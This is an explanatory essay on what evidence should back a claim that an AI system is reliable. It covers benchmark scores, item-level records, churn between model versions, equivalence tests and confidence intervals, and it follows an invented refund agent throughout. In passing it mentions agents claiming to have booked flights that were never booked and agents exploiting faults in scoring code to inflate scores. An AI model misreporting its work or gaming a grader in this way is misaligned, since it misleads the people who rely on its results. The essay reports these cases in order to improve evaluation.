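# What evidence should accompany a claim that an AI system is reliable

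## What a reliability claim says and what a benchmark score reports

Companies that sell AI systems often describe them as reliable, and usually offer a test result as proof. The test is typically a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers, and the result is typically the share of tasks on which the system succeeded. Engineers use "reliability" to mean the probability that a machine or program works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A benchmark score is a different quantity. It can be part of the evidence for reliability, but inferring reliability from it requires several assumptions that a buyer may want to check.

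Suppose a software company sells an agent, a language model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. The agent looks up orders, changes addresses and issues refunds for customers of online shops. The company ran it on 200 test tasks, counted 180 successes, and now advertises it as "90% reliable". A shop has to use that claim to decide whether to let the agent handle refunds.

### How a test produces a score

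*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes the simplest kind of test as giving the system an input and applying grading logic to the output. Each question or task in the test is an item, and one attempt at an item is a run. Anthropic calls these a "task" and a "trial". The grader, which determines whether an output is correct, can be a rule that compares strings, a program, a person, or a second language model, called a judge model.

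An agent's score can depend on what the grader checks, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript (the log of messages, tool calls and returned results) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). In its sample refund task, one grader checks the database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less, a third limits the conversation to ten turns, and a judge model assesses empathy and clarity. A tester may require a pass from every grader or only a high enough combined score, so the same run can succeed under one rule and fail under the other.

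If the grader gives a successful run 1 and a failed run 0, and the system attempts each item once, the company's figure is

score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₂₀₀) / 200 = 180/200 = 0.90,

where yᵢ is the verdict on item i. A single number of this kind, computed over many runs, is an aggregate score. Behind it lie 200 item records, if the company kept them: for each run, the exact input, the output, the grader's judgement and the settings in force.

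The test setup is everything other than the test items that affects the score, including the model version, prompts, sampling settings, tools, time or cost limits, and scoring code. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model from the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops around it. A score measures the two together. It can also depend on which company hosts the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them), warns outside evaluators that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

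### The engineering definition and the parts of a claim

*Reliability and Availability Definitions* (1999), a short list for software engineers, defines reliability as the probability that a system will run in a given environment without failing for a set length of time or a set number of "natural units". A natural unit is a unit of output, such as a transaction, a telephone call or a job. For the shop's agent, it would be a customer request. *Software reliability*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives the example of a system with reliability 0.96 over one week of use by an expert. We can't infer from that figure how reliable the system would be over a month or for a beginner.

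A reliability figure depends heavily on how many requests it covers. If an agent fails on 10% of requests, and failures are independent, the probability that it completes ten requests without a failure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The same agent can therefore be described as 90% reliable over one request or about 35% reliable over ten.

According to SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, nobody can check a reliability figure until four things are stated: the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale. For software, the operating conditions include what people ask it to do. The international vocabulary standard reproduced in the software firm Squoring's glossary treats the probability of failure as depending on the inputs as well as the faults, because the inputs determine whether the program encounters its faults.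 An agent that mishandles refunds in foreign currencies may work almost perfectly for a domestic shop but badly for an exporter. A reliability claim therefore has to specify a population of tasks along with the conditions of use. Engineers know this but still leave it out. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2020) agreed with another member that most analyses ignore the specified environment.

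The definition of failure leaves more room for choice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want it to cover not only wrong results but also unacceptable processes, such as policy violations, unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy. They would count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and a handoff to a human as a success if the system noticed a gap in its reasoning. A shop that bought the agent to save staff time might score both cases the other way round. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce different failure rates, so the seller has to say which one it used.

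A reliability claim also needs to state a confidence level and the configuration tested. Testers observe only the failures in a sample, not the true failure rate, so the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* includes a confidence level in its definition of reliability. Pan and colleagues tie evidence to the exact configuration in use, so after a change of prompt, model, tool or workflow, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects.

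A reliability claim is a statement that a named version of a system will fail no more than a stated amount on stated tasks under stated conditions. To be checkable, it must also define failure and give a level of confidence. The advertisement gives few of these details.

| Part of the claim | In the advertisement | In a version the shop could check |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "The agent" | Release 3.2, with a fixed model, prompts and refund tool |
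| Population of tasks | Missing | Refund and address requests in English that three named shops received in September |
| Conditions of use | Missing | Live order database, ten turns at most, no staff review |
| Definition of failure | Missing | Wrong amount, wrong customer or breach of refund policy; a handover to staff also counts |
| Failure rate | 10%, by implication | At most 15% of requests |
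| Level of confidence | Missing | 95% |

The checkable version uses a failure rate of 15%, not the 10% the advertisement implies, because 20 failures in a sample of 200 requests are compatible with a somewhat higher true rate.

The shop also cannot tell how the company arrived at 180 successes. The company may have given the agent one attempt at each task, or several and counted the best; the International Network points out that the method of combining attempts affects what a test measures. The company's engineers may have adjusted the prompts on the same 200 tasks that they then reported, which the Network lists among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. Another language model may have played the customers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on simulated retail customers in which an agent's success rate moved by up to 9 percentage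 points depending on the simulator. The shop also doesn't know whether the 20 failures were clumsy phrasings or refunds to the wrong person.

How much this matters depends on how the system is used. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a human checks its work but not for full automation.

### Reliability, accuracy, validity and safety

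Reliability has a second technical meaning, which describes a test rather than the system being tested. Psychologists call a test reliable when its scores are consistent and precise, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this usage to AI. A benchmark that scores a system at 60% on every repetition is reliable in this sense, even though the system is not reliable. An erratic judge model can also make a steady agent look erratic.

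Consistency of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for validity, which concerns whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. Caban cites an earlier review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. A fixed scoring rule with this flaw will pass the idle agent every time the test is repeated, so the score is consistent but is weak evidence of skill at booking flights. The related term "validation" applies to systems. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the international standard's definition of validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

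The same document defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. On a benchmark, it usually means the share of correct outputs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The 180 successes are direct evidence of benchmark accuracy, but the shop needs at least generalized accuracy because its customers will ask other questions.

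People use "reliability" in two senses, which differ on whether accuracy across the right population would amount to reliability. In the engineering sense it comes close, because the failure rate per request is one minus the success rate, provided that the grader counts every failure that matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead treats reliability as independent of raw capability and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, because a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. But an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect score on the paper's measure of consistent outcomes, and an engineer would call that agent completely unreliable at the task. A buyer who reads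 a "reliability score" should find out which sense the seller means. The engineering sense is more useful for checking a promise about failures, with consistency as one of the things to examine.

Under the standard's definition, which NIST adopts, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, to mean limits on the severity of failures. A reliable agent can be unsafe. For example, if the company defines success as a completed refund, an agent that pays anyone who asks will score very well but cost the shop a lot of money.

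### From the score to the decision to deploy

The shop cares less about the 200 tasks than about what will happen once the agent has access to its refund system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper whose main case is automated driving, recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, and under what conditions and assumptions. For agents, Kirgis and colleagues break the answer into a chain of inferences, from the score to the agent's capability, and from capability to usefulness in real work and to safe and reliable deployment.

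A benchmark score overstates an agent's capability when the agent finds the answers online or exploits a fault in the scoring code, and understates it when a missing tool or an overly strict grader lowers the score. A capable agent can still fail to be useful when the work demands something the grader ignored. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. A useful agent may still be unfit to deploy if it occasionally makes expensive mistakes, like the customer-service agents in their survey that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

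The line between these steps depends on how the claim is worded. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a budget that cuts an agent off before it has finished. The budget distorts the measurement if the claim is about what the agent can do in general. If the claim is about the agent with exactly that budget, the measurement is sound, and the remaining doubt is whether users will work under the same limit.

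Good evidence for each step of an argument for reliability does not guarantee the conclusion if the studies behind the steps differ in their tasks, users or definitions of error. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that the usual argument covers four different things: a model's answers on a benchmark, the outputs of a product built on that model, the work after human review, and the consequences. In Reynolds's example, vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) on the basis of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

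The same could happen to the shop. The company reports that the agent scores 90% on its test tasks, a trial at another retailer shows that staff catch most of the agent's mistakes, and the shop concludes that few errors will reach its customers. But if the trial was on delivery questions, it doesn't show whether staff would notice a wrong refund. Reynolds also allows for a local study to replace the benchmark. If the shop ran the agent on a fair sample of its own refund requests, under its own rules and with its own staff checking, it would have direct evidence of how many errors would reach its customers. It would then not need the 90% figure, at least until the company changed the model.

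## What an average over test items discards

An average stays the same when its results are rearranged among the test items. If the software company swapped the results of two test tasks, so that the agent failed an address change instead of a refund, the agent's score would not change. A reader who has only the score can work out how many tasks the agent failed, but nothing else about the failures.

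The table gives three invented results for the shop's agent on 100 tasks: 20 refunds and 80 order lookups or address changes. An ordinary failure costs the shop $20 in staff time.

| Result | Score | Refunds correct | Other tasks correct | Costliest failure | Cost of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure on a refund | 90% | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | $20 | $200 |
| Scattered failures | 90% | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | $20 | $200 |
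| One disastrous failure | 90% | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | $40,000, for refunds nobody requested | $40,180 |

Suppose a shop's AI agent fails at one task in ten. If every failure were on a refund, the shop could leave refunds to its staff and let the agent handle everything else. If the failures were scattered across all kinds of tasks, staff would have to check all the agent's work or accept the errors. If one failure were a $40,000 mistake, the shop would want to cap the agent's payouts before it considered success rates.

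The 90% also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. An agent that gets half its refunds right and never fails on other requests would succeed on 97.5% of requests at a shop where 5% are refunds, but on only 70% at a shop where 60% are refunds. Anyone with the item records can redo this calculation for their own shop.

A separate score for each type of task would expose the weakness on refunds, but it would not show that the scattered failures all happened to customers writing in a second language. Reynolds prefers scores by domain to a single total, but warns that they can still hide stable failures within each domain. For example, a law firm can't tell from a high average on legal questions whether the errors come from questions that need current law or from plausible citations that don't support the answers. Reynolds also notes that a bare "fail" in a safety test can mean that the model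 lacked an ability, the policy was ambiguous, the model's instructions conflicted, or the grader was erratic, and that each of these needs a different fix.

Some failures may also come from errors in the test. If the company recorded the wrong expected amount for a refund, an agent that pays the right amount fails the item, and an agent that makes the same mistake as the company passes.

### Churn between two versions

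An audit of one system becomes a comparison as soon as the company updates it. Suppose the company tested release 3.2 of the agent, now offers release 3.3, and tells the shop that the score has not changed. Each item in the test falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | a | b |
| **Old version wrong** | c | d |

With n items in all, the old score is (a + b)/n and the new score is (a + c)/n. Two further quantities follow:

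net change = (c − b)/n

churn = (b + c)/n

Churn is the share of items whose result changed in either direction, while the net change is gains minus losses. If a system scores 90% on the same 100 tasks before and after an update, churn could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It is 0% if the same ten tasks fail both times, and 20% if the update fixed all ten old failures and introduced ten new ones. In the second case, a shop whose staff had learned to take over the tasks that used to fail would have no protection against the new failures.

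Much of the evidence on churn comes from compressed language models. Compression usually means quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often release a compressed model with the claim that it performs as well as the original, and cite two nearly equal scores as support. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that the scores typically differed by 2 points or less while 5% or more of the answers changed, and that this share reached 13.6% with some methods. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), Rababah, Qamar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the share of items that both models get right, which is a/n in the table above. Given the two scores, this share determines the churn.

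### How much churn published scores conceal

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured churn using two public sources of item-by-item results. One is an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023. The other is a set of files that the vendor Neural Magic, now part of Red Hat, released for compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Singh matched each compressed model with its original, task by task, and kept only items where both had received exactly the same prompt.

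This left 1,707 comparisons. The median churn was 12.0% of items and the median net change was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio within a typical comparison was lower, at 3.85. The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, both models scored 42.9% on a set of 198 school geography questions, but compression had made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct.

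Compression methods have improved since 2023. Median churn was 13.7% among the volunteers' models and 4.8% among the vendor's. The median net change fell by almost the same factor, so churn was still about five times the net change. A buyer of a well-compressed model can expect fewer changed answers, but the difference in scores still understates their number by about the same factor.

These figures come from results that people chose to publish, and Singh doesn't offer them as estimates for compression in general. Volunteers decided which models to submit to the leaderboard, and the vendor tested its own products. Many comparisons also use few items, which makes equal numbers of losses and gains more likely to arise by chance.

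Singh also ran a controlled experiment with two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both use a small sample of text, the calibration sample, to decide how to round a model's numbers. Singh compressed four models with each method, using the same five calibration samples for both, and tested the results on two benchmarks. One of the eight resulting comparisons used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Averaged over the five samples, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. The scores and the reported churn give the full table:

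| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPTQ right** | 65.16% | 9.12% |
| **GPTQ wrong** | 8.54% | 17.18% |

On 17.66% of the problems, the model was right when compressed with one method and wrong when compressed with the other. That share is thirty times the gap between the methods' scores. On about another 11%, the answers differed but were scored the same. Singh chose this comparison because it is easy to read, and it is the most extreme of the eight; the median ratio across all eight was 12.7. In five of them, which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample Singh used. A company that compressed its model once with each method and compared the scores could therefore end up choosing between them by luck.

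Some churn would appear even if nobody had changed the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose among fixed options, measures this "noise floor" by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting the answers that change. Singh reports churn without subtracting a noise floor, so some of it may come from how the tests were run. On one small model, Singh found that changing only the test setup altered the results on about as many items as compression did.

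Repeated runs can help separate real changes from noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared successive versions of two small open models, Llama and Qwen, on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Each version answered every question ten times. Cacioli used a test from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would explain. For each question, Cacioli divided the change in success rate by the standard error of that change, and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96.

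| Update | Change in score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse | Subject with more losses than gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | Physics |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Qwen 3 (8B) | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | Law |

A law firm that moved to the newer Qwen because of its higher score would probably have got worse answers on law.

The criterion for a reliable change is lenient, however. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in each pair of models, so for Llama a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough. Two versions that each answer a question correctly half the time will differ by at least that much in about half of such trials, by chance alone. When Cacioli checked the results against randomly shuffled version labels, Qwen had no more losses than chance could produce. But the median shift among questions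 that counted as reliably changed was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, and chance would rarely produce shifts that large.

Cacioli also checked what a single run would have shown for Llama. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were not reliable by the ten-run criterion. A list of changed items from one run of each version is therefore a starting point for an investigation, and some entries will be noise.

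### Testing whether two versions are equivalent

Suppose the company runs both releases of the agent on its 200 tasks. Release 3.3 fails 12 tasks that release 3.2 passed and passes 6 that release 3.2 failed, so the score falls from 90% to 87%. The company has to decide whether this is a real decline.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of question with a form of McNemar's test that uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. The new version is worse overall if and only if more than half of the disagreements are losses. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would have an even chance of being a loss, and the probability of 12 or more losses in 18 disagreements would be about 0.12. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the company has not detected a decline.

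A small enough test will fail to detect almost any difference, so finding no difference between the releases does not show that they perform equally well. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, describes a procedure that can support a claim of equivalence. The procedure comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Before the test, the researcher declares a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference of −m or lower and the other to rule out a true difference of +m or higher. If the tests rule out both, the researcher can treat the two drugs, or two versions of an agent, as equivalent within the margin.

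An equivalence test with margin m checks whether a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, lies entirely between −m and +m. For the two releases, the interval runs from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. If the company had set a margin of 2 points, the releases would fail the test. The data show neither that the new release is worse nor that it is as good, and the company needs more test items to find out.

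Singh adapts the procedure to benchmark results. For each item, the difference between two versions is −1, 0 or +1. If the versions are equally accurate overall, the variance of this difference equals the churn, p. Singh's formula for the number of items needed is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × p / m²

where z_α is 1.645, for a 5% risk of error in each one-sided test, and z_β is 0.842, for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference. With the churn of 17.66% between GPTQ and AWQ and a margin of 2 points, this gives

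n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730.

The experiment had 1,000 items, too few to support a claim that the methods are equivalent within 2 points, but that doesn't mean they differ.

The figure of 2,730 items is too low for an 80% chance of passing, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With 2,730 items and no true difference, each test fails 20% of the time, and they cannot both fail at once, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Lakens allows for this by halving the permitted failure rate, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, does the same for a true difference of zero. This raises the requirement to about 3,782 items, or more if the versions really do differ slightly.

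The error doesn't affect how the formula responds to churn and the margin. Halving the margin still quadruples the number of items needed. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but MMLU needs almost three times as many items because compression typically changes 14.0% of its results, compared with 4.8% on GPQA.

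The formula also gives a practical reason to keep item records. A company that has only the two scores can't pair the results item by item, so it has to treat them as two unrelated samples, which makes its estimate of the difference much less precise. Across the eleven groups of benchmarks in Singh's data, an unpaired comparison would need 2.3 to 14.7 times as many items to reach the same conclusion.

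### An audit of published claims of equivalence

Singh then examined what developers publish when they say that a compressed model matches its original. The audit began with 17 claims from research papers on compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models, and vendors' documentation. Singh dropped one because the recorded sentence did not appear in the source, leaving 16.

None of the 16 sources set a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. None released item-by-item outputs for the tasks its claim rested on, though three released them for other benchmarks. An outside reader therefore could not calculate the churn or run the equivalence test for any of the claims. Singh notes that the missing files would take up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.

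Of the 11 claims that could be assessed, ten had enough test items for a margin of 2 points. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010. Singh treats this case as uncertain because the requirement depends on an assumed rate of churn. With Lakens's correction to the formula, the same ten still have enough items, but the GPTQ paper has too few throughout the range of churn that Singh considered. Another five claims could not be assessed, in most cases because the source left out the number of items or the original model's results. Two of these five presented their main evidence only as an image of a chart.

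The choice of margin had a large effect on these counts. For ten days, Singh's published audit treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and it found four undersized tests. Singh withdrew that reading because a measured result is not an agreed tolerance, and went back to a margin of 2 points for every claim.

Singh used language-model agents to extract the details of each claim, and no second person checked the classifications. Since no source reported its churn, Singh estimated it from the public archive, sometimes using models that were not very similar. The requirements are planning thresholds, which indicate whether a test was large enough to be informative. A test that meets them can still fail to show equivalence. The audit doesn't establish that any of the claims is false, and its 16 sources are too few and too selectively chosen to represent the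 field. Its firmest finding, that the item outputs were missing, is also the simplest to verify.

### Whether the items were sound

A system may fail an item because the item itself is flawed, and researchers can check for this by comparing many models' responses to the same items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive built for this purpose. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. Each record stores the original item separately from the input the model received, along with the model's configuration, its response and one or more scores.

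The paper applies two standard measures from educational testing. An item's difficulty index is its average score across all the models, so a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the other items:

r = correlation(score on the item, score on the rest of the test)

A high r means the item separates strong models from weak ones. If r is near zero, models that do well on the rest of the test have no advantage on the item, and if r is negative, they do worse on it. In either case, the question may be ambiguous or its answer key wrong, but the item may also test a skill that the rest of the benchmark hardly covers.

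OpenEval reports both measures for 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, using 72 models from after June 2024. On 144 of the MMLU items, fewer than a fifth of the models answered correctly, although guessing among the four options would succeed a quarter of the time. Average discrimination on those items was −0.02, so stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones. Wrong answer keys, misleading wording and guesswork could each produce this pattern, and someone would have to read the items to find out which did.

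MMLU-Pro had fewer items with low discrimination, as its designers intended, but some remained despite expert review. Many items had also become easy, with models averaging 80% or higher on each of at least 373 of the 1,000. The test's average therefore includes questions that almost every recent model answers correctly, which do little to distinguish one model from another.

Items can also look sound but measure the wrong thing. One of the tasks in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests, is meant to measure deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. Researchers used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that the same models tend to get right or wrong together, and then sorted the items into three clusters. The clusters largely matched the animal in the answer, which should make no difference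 if the items measured only deduction. One cluster contained all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", another contained 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf", and the third consisted almost entirely of items answered "mouse" or "cat".

This probably happens because models differ in which animal they tend to name. A model that tends to say "wolf", perhaps because people are often afraid of wolves, scores higher on one cluster and lower on the others without reasoning any better. The team calls this a sign of possible misalignment between the test and the skill it is meant to measure, and a second statistical method gave consistent results. A developer who saw only the average would have had no reason to suspect this problem.

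The same kind of analysis gave a more reassuring result on MMLU-Pro. Differences between models appeared to depend mainly on the type of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, rather than the academic subject. This suggests that the benchmark tests reasoning, as its designers intended. But it also suggests that scores by subject, which readers would be most likely to request, may not be the most useful way to break down a model's failures. This interpretation is tentative because GPT-5, a language model, proposed the labels for the types of reasoning, which the team then revised by hand.

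All of these analyses need results from many models. Discrimination is a correlation across models, so it can't be calculated from just one. Even with dozens, the estimates for single items are rough. When the team repeatedly sampled 72 models from a pool of 122, the ranking of items stayed stable, but the 90% interval for an item's discrimination was about 0.23 wide on average. An item with an estimated discrimination of 0.1 could easily be useless or moderately informative.

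An auditor of a single system can learn less. If the shop's agent fails a task in all ten runs, the auditor can tell that the failure is stable, but not whether other agents would fail too. The auditor can still read the task, the agent's output and the expected answer, and may spot a wrong answer key. The auditor can also find a habit like the one in the deduction test. If 180 of the company's 200 tasks called for approving a refund and 20 for declining one, an agent that approved every request would score 90%. The auditor would see this habit by sorting the results by expected answer.

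To learn whether a task separates good agents from bad ones, the auditor needs results from other agents. For a public benchmark, an archive such as OpenEval may already have them. For the company's private tasks, the auditor would have to run several other agents on the same items, with the company's permission. Many models share training data or descend from one another, so those agents might make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Ten of them would therefore provide less evidence about a task than ten independent test-takers.

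## From a sample of trials to a failure rate in use

Even if all 200 of the company's tasks are sound, they are only a sample of the requests the agent could receive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use a test score to estimate a language model's performance on that wider population. The possible error in the estimate depends on how many tasks the testers used and how they chose them.

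### The interval around 180 successes in 200

If the tasks are independent random draws, and each run either succeeds or fails, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For an observed failure rate p̂ in n runs, the standard error is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.021

and the usual 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, which here runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. The 95% describes the method: if the company repeated the test many times with fresh samples of 200 tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks.

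This formula approximates the binomial distribution by a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and compares it with alternatives, including the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. The choice matters little for the company's result but a great deal when failures are few:

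| Result | Bell-curve formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures in 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| 2 failures in 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

The bell-curve formula allows a negative failure rate in the second row and implies that the agent certainly never fails in the third. For the company's actual result, all three methods support the 15% limit in the checkable version of its claim, but none supports the 10% that the advertisement implies.

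### Items that fail together

The interval is too narrow if the tasks are not independent. Suppose the company wrote 50 customer scenarios and worded each in four ways to make 200 tasks. If the agent fails all four versions of five scenarios, it has 20 failures in 200 tasks, but the evidence is roughly equivalent to 5 failures in 50 because the company tested only 50 separate situations.

Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for this. In the version that Miller gives, the analyst adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster:

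SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items from one cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When items in a cluster succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the example it doubles, from 2.1 to 4.2 points, and the bell-curve interval widens to between 1.7% and 18.3%. If each of the 20 failures had instead occurred in a different scenario, the formula would give 1.7 points, slightly less than the uncorrected figure. The score is 90% in both cases, so only someone with the item records can tell which standard error applies.

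Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on RACE-H, another reading test, by only a tenth. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated clustered questions and found that the corrected intervals could also fail on small tests, so it favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

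Repeated runs raise the same problem. If the company ran each of its 200 tasks ten times, it would have 2,000 results, and the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points. But ten attempts at one refund reveal little about other refunds. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

where K is the number of runs per item. If the same 20 tasks fail every time, all the variance is between items, and the standard error stays at 2.1 points however often the company repeats the test. If every task has the same 10% chance of failing on each run, all the variance is within items, and 0.7 points is correct. Most systems fall in between. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run per item cuts the variance by a third, and no number of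 runs can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce uncertainty further, the company has to add tasks.

The calculations are easy once the records exist. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a small software library that computes the intervals from the table of item results that testing software already produces.

### After zero failures

Suppose the agent had passed all 200 tasks. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

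(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 200 runs the bound is 1.5%. The table gave 1.8% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail. A shop with 1,000 requests a month could therefore see up to 15 failures a month from an agent that passed all 200 runs, and this would be consistent with the test result.

The same formula shows how much testing is needed to support a claim of a very low failure rate. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. To support that claim at 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 300,000 independent trials (3/0.00001) with no failures. The shop would take 25 years to generate that many requests. If one trial failed, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the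 company would need about 474,000 trials.

A good system can also fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, and even one with a tenth of that rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A tester who expects some failures needs to plan a larger sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which concerns tests for safety-related AI, considers a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted one. If the permitted rate is 1 in 100,000, its formula gives about 770,000 randomly chosen test cases for an estimate precise enough to separate the two rates.

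Published results near zero often lack the number of independent trials, n, that these calculations need. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted challenges, each of which the model attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts is n. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even harder to interpret, because 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. The paper selected only one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

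### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers met this problem decades before language models, when computers took over control of aircraft and nuclear plants. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was a failure probability of about one in a billion per hour or per flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for that. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for one failure would be 114 years.

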